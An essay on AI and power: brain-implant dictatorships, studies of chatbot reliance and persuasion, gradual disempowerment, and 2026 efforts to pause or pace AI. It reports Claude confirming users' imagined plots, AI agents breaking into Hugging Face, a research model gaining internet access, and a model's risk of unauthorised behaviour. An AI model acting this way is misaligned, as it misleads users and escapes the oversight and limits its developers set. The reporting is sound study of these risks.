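A dictator who wanted to control a population through brain implants would have to operate on people on a huge scale. Suppose a surgical team could fit ten people a day, 300 days a year. A thousand such teams would need almost 17 years to reach 50 million people. By then they would also be replacing worn-out devices and operating on children born since the programme began. People waiting for surgery would know about the plan and could still resist it, so the programme could easily provoke the revolt it was meant to prevent.

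A regime might not need to give everyone an implant, though. Ceaușescu fell when the army abandoned him, so a ruler might start with those whose loyalty matters most. A hundred teams working at the same rate could give implants to 100,000 officers, police commanders and senior officials in four months. The government could make the operation a condition of promotion, so that ambitious people would volunteer. But these people also have the weapons, and they might remove a ruler who proposed to operate on them.

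People might also choose to buy implants, perhaps to work faster or treat depression, and a later government could take over the software. Rafferty expects companies to record brain data to improve their products, and governments to demand it, as they already do with other personal data. He doubts that governments could keep the technology out of dictators' hands, because interfaces need no rare material like enriched uranium and any state could take a consumer product apart to copy it. This gradual route seems more plausible than mass surgery, but it depends on millions of healthy people wanting an implant that can stimulate as well as read, and no company is close to selling one.

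### From silent words to loyalty

The participants in the inner-speech experiments helped train the software by providing up to an hour of imagined sentences on cue, in addition to earlier recordings of attempted speech. Someone who didn't want to be decoded could spoil the results by imagining the wrong words during training. This defence may weaken as companies learn to transfer decoders between people, as Neuralink has already done with cursor control.

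It is harder to see how a decoder for words would become a detector for disloyalty. The motor cortex handles the sounds a person might make, and people can dislike a ruler without putting it into words. Researchers can check a word decoder against a sentence they have chosen, but nobody has a reliable record of citizens' secret hatred of the government against which to check a disloyalty detector. Complex opinions probably also take a different form in each brain. Decoders do well when the choice is simple. Haider describes a 2016 experiment in which software learned from seven epilepsy patients' brain activity to tell whether they were seeing a face, a house or a blank screen, and was right 96% of the time.

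Even a very accurate detector would make many mistakes. In a country of 50 million people with 10,000 plotters, a test that is 99% accurate for both plotters and innocent people would catch 9,900 plotters but also accuse about 500,000 innocent people. Only about one suspect in 50 would be guilty. A brutal regime might punish them all, but that would make it many enemies. It would also have to separate plotters from the much larger number of people who silently curse the leader but do nothing about it.

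A poor detector could still frighten people. Haider compares brain-reading to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching and so behave as if he always is. Citizens who believed the state could read their minds might try not to have certain thoughts. But this fear is fragile, because if a few people had treasonous thoughts for a year without being arrested, others would start to hear about it.

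Stimulation has a similar gap. To produce loyalty, a device would need to recognise when someone was thinking about the leader and attach a particular feeling to the thought. The evidence from patients shows much blunter effects, though Rafferty believes that finely tuned interfaces can already link emotions to concepts. Punishing a thought would be easier than replacing it with affection, since pain and fear don't need to be precise. Even then, wearers might learn to think about the leader in ways the software missed. Making everyone passive might be easier still, but a country of apathetic people would have trouble running its power stations or fighting a war.

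### Who controls the implants

Rafferty suggests that hackers could free people who already have implants by breaking into the system, or that someone could disable the implants with an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that destroys electronics. He argues that implants would be hard to protect from a pulse because shielding is bulky and would block the signals they need. But a pulse strong enough to destroy implants could also shut down hospitals, and it might not return people to how they were, since years of reward and punishment can leave habits that outlast the device.

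In a comment in *Nature*, 27 experts who call themselves the Morningside Group warned that companies, hackers and governments could use brain interfaces to manipulate people, according to Futurism's *Brain Hacking*. If all of a country's soldiers had implants, its enemies would try very hard to hack the software, and a single breach might give them control of the whole army.

The dictator's own technicians are an even closer danger. Whoever can update the implants can decide whom the wearers obey. A general who wants to overthrow a normal dictator has to win over other officers, any of whom might betray him, but an engineer with the right password might need nobody else. The ruler could fit the engineers with implants too, but somebody would have to maintain those and check that they worked. He could divide control among several people, which would make a secret takeover harder, but they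 could still conspire. If he gave the job to an AI, he would have to be sure it was loyal to him, which is the alignment problem again.

Implants don't obviously solve the problem that worried Caplan, either. Deng spent decades in Mao's party before he changed its course. If implants make officials love one man, the officials may not know whom to obey when he dies, and rivals may fight over the system that controls them. If implants make people obey whoever holds office, the next leader can change the country's direction unopposed, and might even set everyone free. To keep the regime the same for centuries, each leader would have to accept a device that stopped him from changing his own mind. A dictator might well impose this on his heirs, especially if he feared they would condemn him after his death, as Khrushchev condemned Stalin.

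So the claim that such regimes would never fall looks too strong. Implants might make popular revolts much rarer but palace coups easier, and each change of ruler would give somebody the chance to switch the system off. Still, a country could pass from one tyrant to another without ever becoming free, so frequent coups wouldn't necessarily save Rafferty's free states.

### Whether a dictator would need implants

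Governments can already learn a great deal about people without brain implants. AI can read everyone's messages, track their faces from camera to camera and notice when two critics of the government start to meet. Noahpinion's *The Super-Scary Theory of the 21st Century* describes China's use of AI for social control and suggests that digital technology may be strengthening autocracies while causing chaos in democracies, though it is too early to tell whether this will continue.

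Ordinary surveillance would miss an official who never says or does anything suspicious, but he can't do the regime much harm until he talks to someone, and surveillance might catch him then. 80,000 Hours notes that war, resistance and failed succession plans have usually brought totalitarian states down. Resisters have to find each other and agree on a time and place, so a government that can disrupt their plans doesn't need to know their private opinions. Brain-reading would help the regime most against a sudden change of heart, such as a soldier's decision not to fire on a crowd.

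A ruler could replace such soldiers with machines. Drones can follow orders without implants, and a government can buy thousands of them without operating on anyone. AI could take over much of the work of the police and civil service in the same way. The ruler would still have to trust the AI and the people who maintain it, but he would have the same problem with implants. AI is also advancing much faster than brain interfaces, so a ruler who wanted to make his dictatorship permanent could probably use AI decades before he could use implants.

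This weakens Rafferty's case that implants are a major risk factor in their own right, but his warning about free states still holds. The arithmetic is the same whether dictatorships stop falling because their subjects can't want freedom or because machines have made their subjects' wishes irrelevant. Implants would matter most in a country that still depended on human soldiers and workers, since a ruler who no longer needed people would have little reason to pay for their loyalty.

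## What reliance on chatbots does to judgment and values

According to Torres, Altman has suggested that a merge might start with people becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". This kind of merging doesn't require better implants, so researchers can already study its effects. They have spent several years testing how chatbots affect their users' skills and opinions, and the results are more mixed than news headlines imply.

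### When a tool counts as part of the mind

The best-known argument that a tool can be part of someone's mind comes from *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, records what he learns in a notebook he always carries, so he looks up the address there and sets off too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and they see no good reason to treat it differently because it is outside his body.

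This doesn't make everything a person looks up part of their mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always carries it, can consult it easily and trusts its contents without checking. He also accepted each fact as true when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure this is necessary.

A chatbot on a phone is always available and easy to consult, and some people trust it without checking. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that humans have always built tools into their thinking, and that fears about AI repeat an old one. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king complains that writing will make people forgetful. Clark finds encouragement in the board game Go, where human players began to make better and more original moves after programs beat the champions. He still thinks some uses of AI can be harmful, and wants people to learn "cognitive hygiene",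 which includes knowing when to trust a tool.

Otto, the man with Alzheimer's disease in "The Extended Mind", relies on a notebook that he wrote himself and that stays as he left it, whereas a company trains a chatbot and can change it overnight. A chatbot can also argue with its users and flatter them. The same model may advise hundreds of millions of people, so a slant in its answers pushes them all in the same direction. This makes automatic trust an awkward test of whether a tool is part of someone's mind, because the more readily people accept a chatbot's answers, the better it meets the test and the more easily the company can influence them.

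### Learning less and forgetting how

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest evidence on skill, from a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils in mathematics lessons at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The trial randomised about fifty classes and covered four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others had GPT Tutor, which used teachers' input to give hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the university where most of the researchers work. The rest used textbooks and other ordinary materials.

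GPT Base raised pupils' practice grades by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. On a later test without AI, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, so a pupil who would have got 60 marks got about 50. GPT Tutor's better design removed most of the harm. But despite their higher practice grades, the pupils who used it did no better on the test than those who had practised alone, as KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* points out.

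AI can teach mathematics in some settings. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people, in which ChatGPT's hints produced learning gains of 17%, against 1.85% for people who got no help. Hints written by human tutors produced slightly smaller gains, but the difference could have been due to chance. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* found that AI could help disadvantaged pupils manage their own learning when its designers stopped it from giving answers. Even Microsoft, which sells AI, acknowledges in its 2025 review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* that chatbots can impair memory and critical thinking when pupils use them without guidance.

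Besides learning less, people may give up sooner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a reading experiment with 168 participants. The researchers gave about half of them AI help, then took it away. This group solved 76% of the last three problems on average, compared with 89% for those who had worked alone throughout, and skipped more problems. Experiments with mathematics problems gave similar results. But the participants had only just lost the AI, so some may have been annoyed rather than less able, and nobody knows how they would have done a week later.

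The Turkish pupils failed to learn something new. The main evidence that people can also lose a skill after decades of practice comes from doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspicious spots on the screen in late 2021. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that when these doctors worked without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the software arrived and 22.4% during the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the real change could be small or very serious.

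Zhou thinks the software may not have been to blame. The two groups of patients differed in sex and in how many were sedated, and the Polish researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which could matter a great deal. The doctors also didn't find fewer advanced adenomas. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found no other direct evidence that AI had made clinicians worse at working without it.

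Some other studies found no loss of skill. In a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors kept getting better at finding adenomas without the software. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss in skill. But a letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without the software as with it. The letter suggests that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, the software could impair doctors' judgment while they use it, even if they lose no skill.

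A lost skill does harm only when the tool is missing or wrong. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. Suppose a hospital's detection rate rose by those 8 percentage points with AI and fell by 6 points, as in Poland, without it. The hospital would find more adenomas overall than before it adopted AI as long as it used AI for more than 43% of examinations. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from very different hospitals, and finding more adenomas doesn't always prevent more cancer. But it helps explain why a hospital might sensibly accept some loss of skill, and why it would then find the software hard to give up.

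*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) is the most widely quoted study in this field and one of the smallest. Nataliya Kosmyna of MIT and her colleagues divided 54 people into three equal groups. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no tools. Scalp electrodes recorded the weakest connections between brain regions in the ChatGPT group. After the first essay, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence they had just submitted, compared with two people in each of the other groups.

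The memory result is striking but hardly surprising, since people rarely remember sentences they didn't write. The brain recordings are harder to interpret, because a brain also works less hard when a task is easy. In the final session, people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and people who had written unaided used it. Only 18 people came back for that session, which is far too few to show lasting damage.

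Reliance on AI can also affect people who don't use it. Alp Sungu, who worked on the Turkish mathematics trial, has since run an experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils. According to FutureEd, an education think tank, Sungu thinks that teachers may be letting AI write homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own, and that the results aren't good enough.

### Whose opinion is it?

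Writing assistants can change people's opinions. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an assistant that suggested words as they typed and was set to favour one side. These people argued for that side more often in their posts, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions had moved towards it too.

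In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024), Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others then ran two experiments with about 2,600 people on issues such as the death penalty. Opinions shifted again, and most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased. Warning them before or after they wrote didn't help. The arguments in the suggestions didn't fully explain the effect, so people may have persuaded themselves partly by typing the words.

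Conversations with chatbots can change people's political opinions. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models. More than a third of the change in opinion remained a month later. Training a model to persuade made it considerably more effective, but the methods that made models most persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

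The same power can correct people's mistakes. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI that argued against it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later. So chatbots can leave people better or worse informed, depending largely on what somebody has set them up to do. In all these experiments, researchers set up the chatbots and published what they had done, which a company or government might not do.

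### What people hand over in real conversations

Experiments show how chatbots can affect people, but not how often they do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked for Anthropic. To protect privacy, the researchers had an AI model rate each conversation.

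Researchers looked for conversations with Claude that could leave someone with false beliefs, replace their moral judgment with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because they can seldom tell from a transcript what the person really values or did next. In the severe cases, Claude told people that imagined plots against them were "CONFIRMED", or wrote dozens of romantic messages for someone to send word for word and said how many hours to wait before replying.

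Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe kind, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. In software development, which made up around 40% of use, it was below 1%. A much smaller number of conversations showed signs that harm had actually happened. Some users had sent a message the AI wrote and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think they missed many such cases, because people don't always come back to tell the chatbot.

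We also can't tell from a rate per conversation how many people are at risk. If the risk were the same for everybody, someone who had five conversations a day, or more than 1,800 a year, would average more than one severe conversation a year at the 0.076% rate. But the risk almost certainly varies, because the rates were much higher among people who were in crisis or already dependent on the AI. The study couldn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next, so a few people might account for nearly all the severe cases.

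Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, though less often when they showed signs of regretting acting on the AI's words. Training a chatbot only to please people might therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that its scores did little to encourage or discourage such behaviour.

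In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise could mean that users were handing over more of their judgment, that they had become more willing to discuss personal problems, or that different people were leaving ratings.

Handing over a task isn't always a loss. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them or to act on that judgment.

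### Gradual disempowerment

Even people who keep their skills could lose influence if nobody needed them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that modern societies serve people fairly well largely because they depend on human participation. The title refers to the gradual loss of human influence over society as institutions come to rely on AI instead.

Companies make products such as coffee because workers want them and can afford them. Wages make up about 60% of US national output, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to care what they wanted. Calculators took over arithmetic but left people to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do both, so displaced workers may have no harder job to move up to.

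Governments need people too, for taxes and armies. If machines replaced soldiers and AI companies paid most of the taxes, rulers would have less need for educated, contented citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that depend on oil revenue, whose rulers often give little attention to the public.

Culture has had a similar safeguard. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, because it needed people to spread it. If AI systems wrote most of the books and talked mostly to each other, a harmful idea could keep spreading whatever it did to humans. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, calls this one of the paper's best points.

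Each of these losses can make the others worse. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for laws that let them replace more workers, and pay for advertising that makes this seem normal. The obvious remedies may also backfire. If a government taxed AI and gave everyone an income, people would depend on the government for their living. The government would no longer depend on them for revenue, so democracy might survive only as long as those in power wanted it to.

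People could be disempowered even if every AI obeyed them, and their lives might be comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "relative" disempowerment, in which people may still grow richer but control a shrinking part of a booming economy, from "absolute" disempowerment, in which they struggle to get land, energy or food because AI can put these to more profitable use. They think absolute disempowerment could end in extinction.

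Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which one loss leads to another but overlook the resistance that these losses could provoke, which could slow the process. People who expect to lose their jobs may organise, strike or vote for politicians who promise to restrict AI, possibly long before AI can do everything. Jedlička therefore finds a smooth slide towards powerlessness unlikely, though he expects major social conflict and doesn't assume that resistance would go well.

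Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and stop it, and argue that companies and countries that held back would lose to those that didn't. That is a strong reason to expect pressure, but it doesn't establish who would win. The comparison with oil states is also less gloomy than it looks. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains one of the world's most democratic countries, perhaps because it was a democracy before it found any. It is only a partial counterexample, because most Norwegians still work and pay taxes.

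A more lurid version of the argument spread online in October 2026. On October 20, Futurism published *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026), which cites interviews by CBS News. But the phrase "empty vessel" in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* is the reporter's, not any expert's. The reporter wrote that bots might take over more and more of people's tasks until only an empty vessel was left, with users reduced to "thoughtless 'approvers'". Landymore described people as vessels waiting for a bot's decisions, and the headline added that AI would control them.

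The experts' own warnings are less dramatic, and don't imply that chatbot users are about to lose their minds. Kulveit told CBS News that states that don't need their citizens are less likely to be democratic. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, said that people lose skills they stop practising, and may then have no one who can step in when the AI fails.

### From personal habits to a danger for the species

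A bad result on a mathematics test is far from an existential catastrophe. Most of the experiments measured people within hours or months, so they can't show that reliance on AI does permanent damage. The longest study of doctors found that their unaided skill improved. People can also relearn skills if somebody still knows how to teach them. The risk would be greater for children who never learned to reason through a problem alone, especially if their teachers hadn't either, but no study has followed such children into adulthood.

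The evidence from earlier tools is partly reassuring. Plato's king was partly right that writing would weaken memory, since few people now learn long epics by heart, but libraries hold far more than anyone could memorize. When pocket calculators reached schools, many parents feared that children would forget how to do sums. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept up their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was children of about ten, for whom regular use seemed to hold those skills back. The effect of calculators depended on pupils' age and teaching, much as the effect of the chatbot in Turkey depended on its design.

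Unlike calculators, chatbots answer moral questions, such as whether the death penalty is justified. A person who forgets long division can still tell whether a politician is lying, but one who has stopped checking a chatbot's claims may not be able to tell when the chatbot is wrong. This is the skill people would most need to supervise AI, and its loss may be the hardest to notice.

Chatbots can change society without affecting everyone. If one side would win an election by 51% to 49%, slightly more than one voter in a hundred switching sides would reverse the result. Friends and newspapers also change people's votes, but in different directions, so their effects partly cancel out. A model that millions of people consult could influence them all in the same direction. Competing chatbots with different slants would reduce this danger, though they might divide the public in other ways.

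The effects that would be hardest to undo are losses of power more than losses of skill. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require people to become less intelligent, since a brilliant chemist can still lose her job to a cheaper AI. Sharma and colleagues expect that before AI replaces workers, teams of people and AI will outcompete people working alone. If the people on those teams mostly approved whatever the AI suggested, its values could start to shape the economy while humans still held all the jobs. Workers could still go on strike then, but the threat would be much weaker once the AI could manage without them.

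## What slowing AI means, and what has been tried

If people are losing influence because AI advances faster than they can respond, one obvious remedy is to slow it down. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the simplest reason for doing so, which is that safety work takes time, even if AIs end up doing most of it. But "slowing AI" can mean anything from one company postponing a product by a month to a treaty that bans a technology for decades.

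A pause halts specified AI work for a fixed time or until a condition is met. Pacing means developing or releasing AI more slowly than is possible, so that safety work can keep up. The table sets out the main proposals, which people often combine.

| Proposal | What slows | Who decides | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pause | Training of models above some level | Companies, or governments if companies refuse | A date |
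| Ban until conditions are met | Development of a particular kind of AI | Governments | Evidence of safety, public consent or both |
| Release only after safety tests | Sale and public use, and sometimes training | The developer, or a regulator | Passing the tests |
| Limits on computing power | Large training runs | Governments | A change in the law or treaty |
| Pacing by one company | That company's training or releases | Its executives | Their own judgement |
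| Differential development | Dangerous technologies, while protective ones speed up | Funders, governments and developers | Nothing in particular |

### A six-month pause and an open-ended ban

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, a non-profit called the Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers, who included Musk and Russell, asked all AI companies to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the companies to use that time to agree on shared safety rules, and governments to impose a pause if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company paused. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

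The letter was clearer about how long the pause should last than about what had to stop. Nobody could be sure before training a model whether it would be more powerful than GPT-4, and during the pause a company could still have improved GPT-4 itself, bought chips and hired researchers. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI wasn't yet training GPT-5, so his company might have complied for months without changing its plans much. An end date makes a pause easier to accept because companies know roughly what they are giving up, but it also lets work resume on schedule even if the safety rules aren't ready.

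The same institute organised the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. This time the signers wanted a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make today's AI possible, signed, as did the Republican strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

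This avoids an arbitrary date, but somebody would have to decide when scientists agreed. Requiring nine experts in ten to agree would let a fairly small group of doubters keep the ban in place forever, while requiring only a bare majority could end it when nearly half the field still expected a disaster. Governments would also have trouble knowing what to ban, since nobody can say which training run will produce superintelligence. They would probably have to stop companies short of it, at a level they could measure.

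The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group known for a grim 2025 forecast about AI, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow research until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Like the 2023 letter, their plan has an end date, but it asks for well over a decade of slower progress instead of a short pause.

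### Safety tests and limits on chips

Leading companies already hold models back until they pass tests. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model whose dangerous abilities reach the "High" level until the company has reduced the risks enough. If the abilities reach "Critical", OpenAI must have safeguards during development too. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends what to do, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

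The distinction between release and development matters because a company that faces limits only on release can still train a powerful model, keep it in-house and use it to build the next one. Products would reach the public more slowly, but research would continue at full speed.

In an essay of 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a law requiring AI models to be tested by government agencies or outside organisations they license. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he also wanted to block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz broadly supports these ideas in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but he doubts that testing alone would restrain companies and thinks a determined company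 could game the risk reports Amodei wants.

Governments could instead limit computing power. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and a large data centre is much easier to detect than a new idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most drastic proposal of this kind in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* summarises the proposal as an immediate worldwide halt, with a treaty to gather and monitor computing power, a ban on research that makes AI more capable and, as a last resort, action against data centres that break the rules.

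A fixed limit on computing power would become less effective as researchers found more efficient methods. If the computing needed to train a given model halved every year, after three years a company could legally build a model that would have needed eight times the limit when the limit was set. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or also restrict research, which is much harder to police.

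Differential development, such as Buterin's defensive acceleration, is meant to avoid slowing everything, but it is hard to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. For example, an AI that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who use them to break in.

### What the companies did in 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement calling for a way to slow AI. Amodei and two other Anthropic co-founders signed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Altman told reporters that OpenAI helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

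The signers wanted the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI if it became necessary, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They also said that no single company could risk slowing down alone, though OpenAI was doing so within weeks.

In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by halting research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then let the runs restart one by one under tighter security. On 7 August it announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing. Its own framework therefore required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber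 capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller runs. It was also monitoring its models much more closely, and this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Safeguards like these can slow research even without a pause. GPT-6 Astra was on the market by 11 September.

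That month Altman talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). OpenAI soon paused on its own, and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It promised to resume only when it was confident it had more safeguards, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

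This pause was meant to last until a condition was met, and it lasted only 11 days because OpenAI both chose the condition and judged whether it had met it. A sceptic could object that OpenAI was assessing its own work, though a company that discovers a fault in its own security is often the first to know when it has fixed it.

During the pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the tests seem to have stopped one model without delaying the next for long.

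On the same day, OpenAI proposed a rule that could matter more than either delay. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Training would then stop by default until someone made the case for restarting it, whereas at present someone usually has to make the case for stopping.

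Anthropic followed on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a very large amount of data. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted better alignment and security, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

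The delay involved reassigning staff as well as leaving a data centre idle. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following them, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Even so, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

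The sharpest criticism is that outsiders can't check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in October, in its filing to sell shares to the public. The same critic concedes that the filing is a reason to believe the claim, since a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors in one.

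Anthropic is also trying a limited form of differential development. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable, but can use it for safety and security work. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic itself decides which kind of research a project is, and many projects could count as either. For instance, a better way to find a model's mistakes can make the model both safer and more useful.

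### Why six weeks can shrink to a few days

Anthropic's delay of six weeks, or 42 days, could postpone dangerous AI capabilities in the world as a whole by only a few days.

Anthropic is still doing smaller-scale research, which Amodei acknowledges will offset part of the delay. When the big training run starts in January, researchers will have had longer to improve their methods, so the model may be better than the one they would have started training in November.

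Much of the rest disappears because Anthropic has rivals. The world first faces a dangerous capability when the first company develops it, whichever company that is. Suppose Anthropic would have got there on day *A*, its fastest rival would get there on day *B*, and the real delay to Anthropic's work is *d* days. If nobody else changes their plans, then

delay for the world = min(*d*, max(0, *B* − *A*))

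Anthropic's delay doesn't change the date if the rival was going to be first anyway, and it gains the world at most five days if Anthropic was five days ahead. Amodei himself says that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A hypothetical example shows how much the effect can shrink. Suppose continuing research makes up for two thirds of the 42 days, leaving a real delay of 14 days. If four companies were equally likely to be first, Anthropic would be first a quarter of the time. Even if it led by more than two weeks whenever it was first, the average delay for the world would be 14 ÷ 4, or 3.5 days. If all four companies slowed by 14 days, the world's delay would be the full 14 days.

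A delay can be worthwhile even if it barely changes the date, because Anthropic might use the time to catch a fault in its model or stop someone stealing it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay now postpones about as much progress as a three-month delay would have then.

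Rivals might also follow Anthropic's example. Amodei says other companies become more interested in a safety practice once job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. If his delay helped win support for a compulsory wait, it could matter far more than the few days alone. Mowshowitz accepts that companies copy each other's good practices, but he thinks Anthropic's effort to stay at the front also pushes the others to race towards superintelligence.

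### Who should set the speed

Far more US adults want to slow AI down than speed it up, but that doesn't show which remedy they want. They might disagree about whether to ban superintelligence or just build fewer data centres.

In a survey with a question closer to the 2025 statement, 64% of US adults said developers shouldn't build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or shouldn't build it at all. The Future of Life Institute commissioned the survey while campaigning for a ban, so its wording deserves some caution. People might also answer differently if slowing AI meant waiting longer for a new medicine.

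On 23 November 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He didn't specify any work that companies should stop in the meantime. The framework could include a pause or a limit on computing power, but it could also consist mostly of testing and reporting.

OpenAI has changed its emphasis on who should set limits on AI. Its 2023 *Governance of superintelligence* said that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, though OpenAI didn't yet know how they could do so. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published a few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. They want AI companies to agree on the limits and show that their safeguards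 are good enough before crossing each one.

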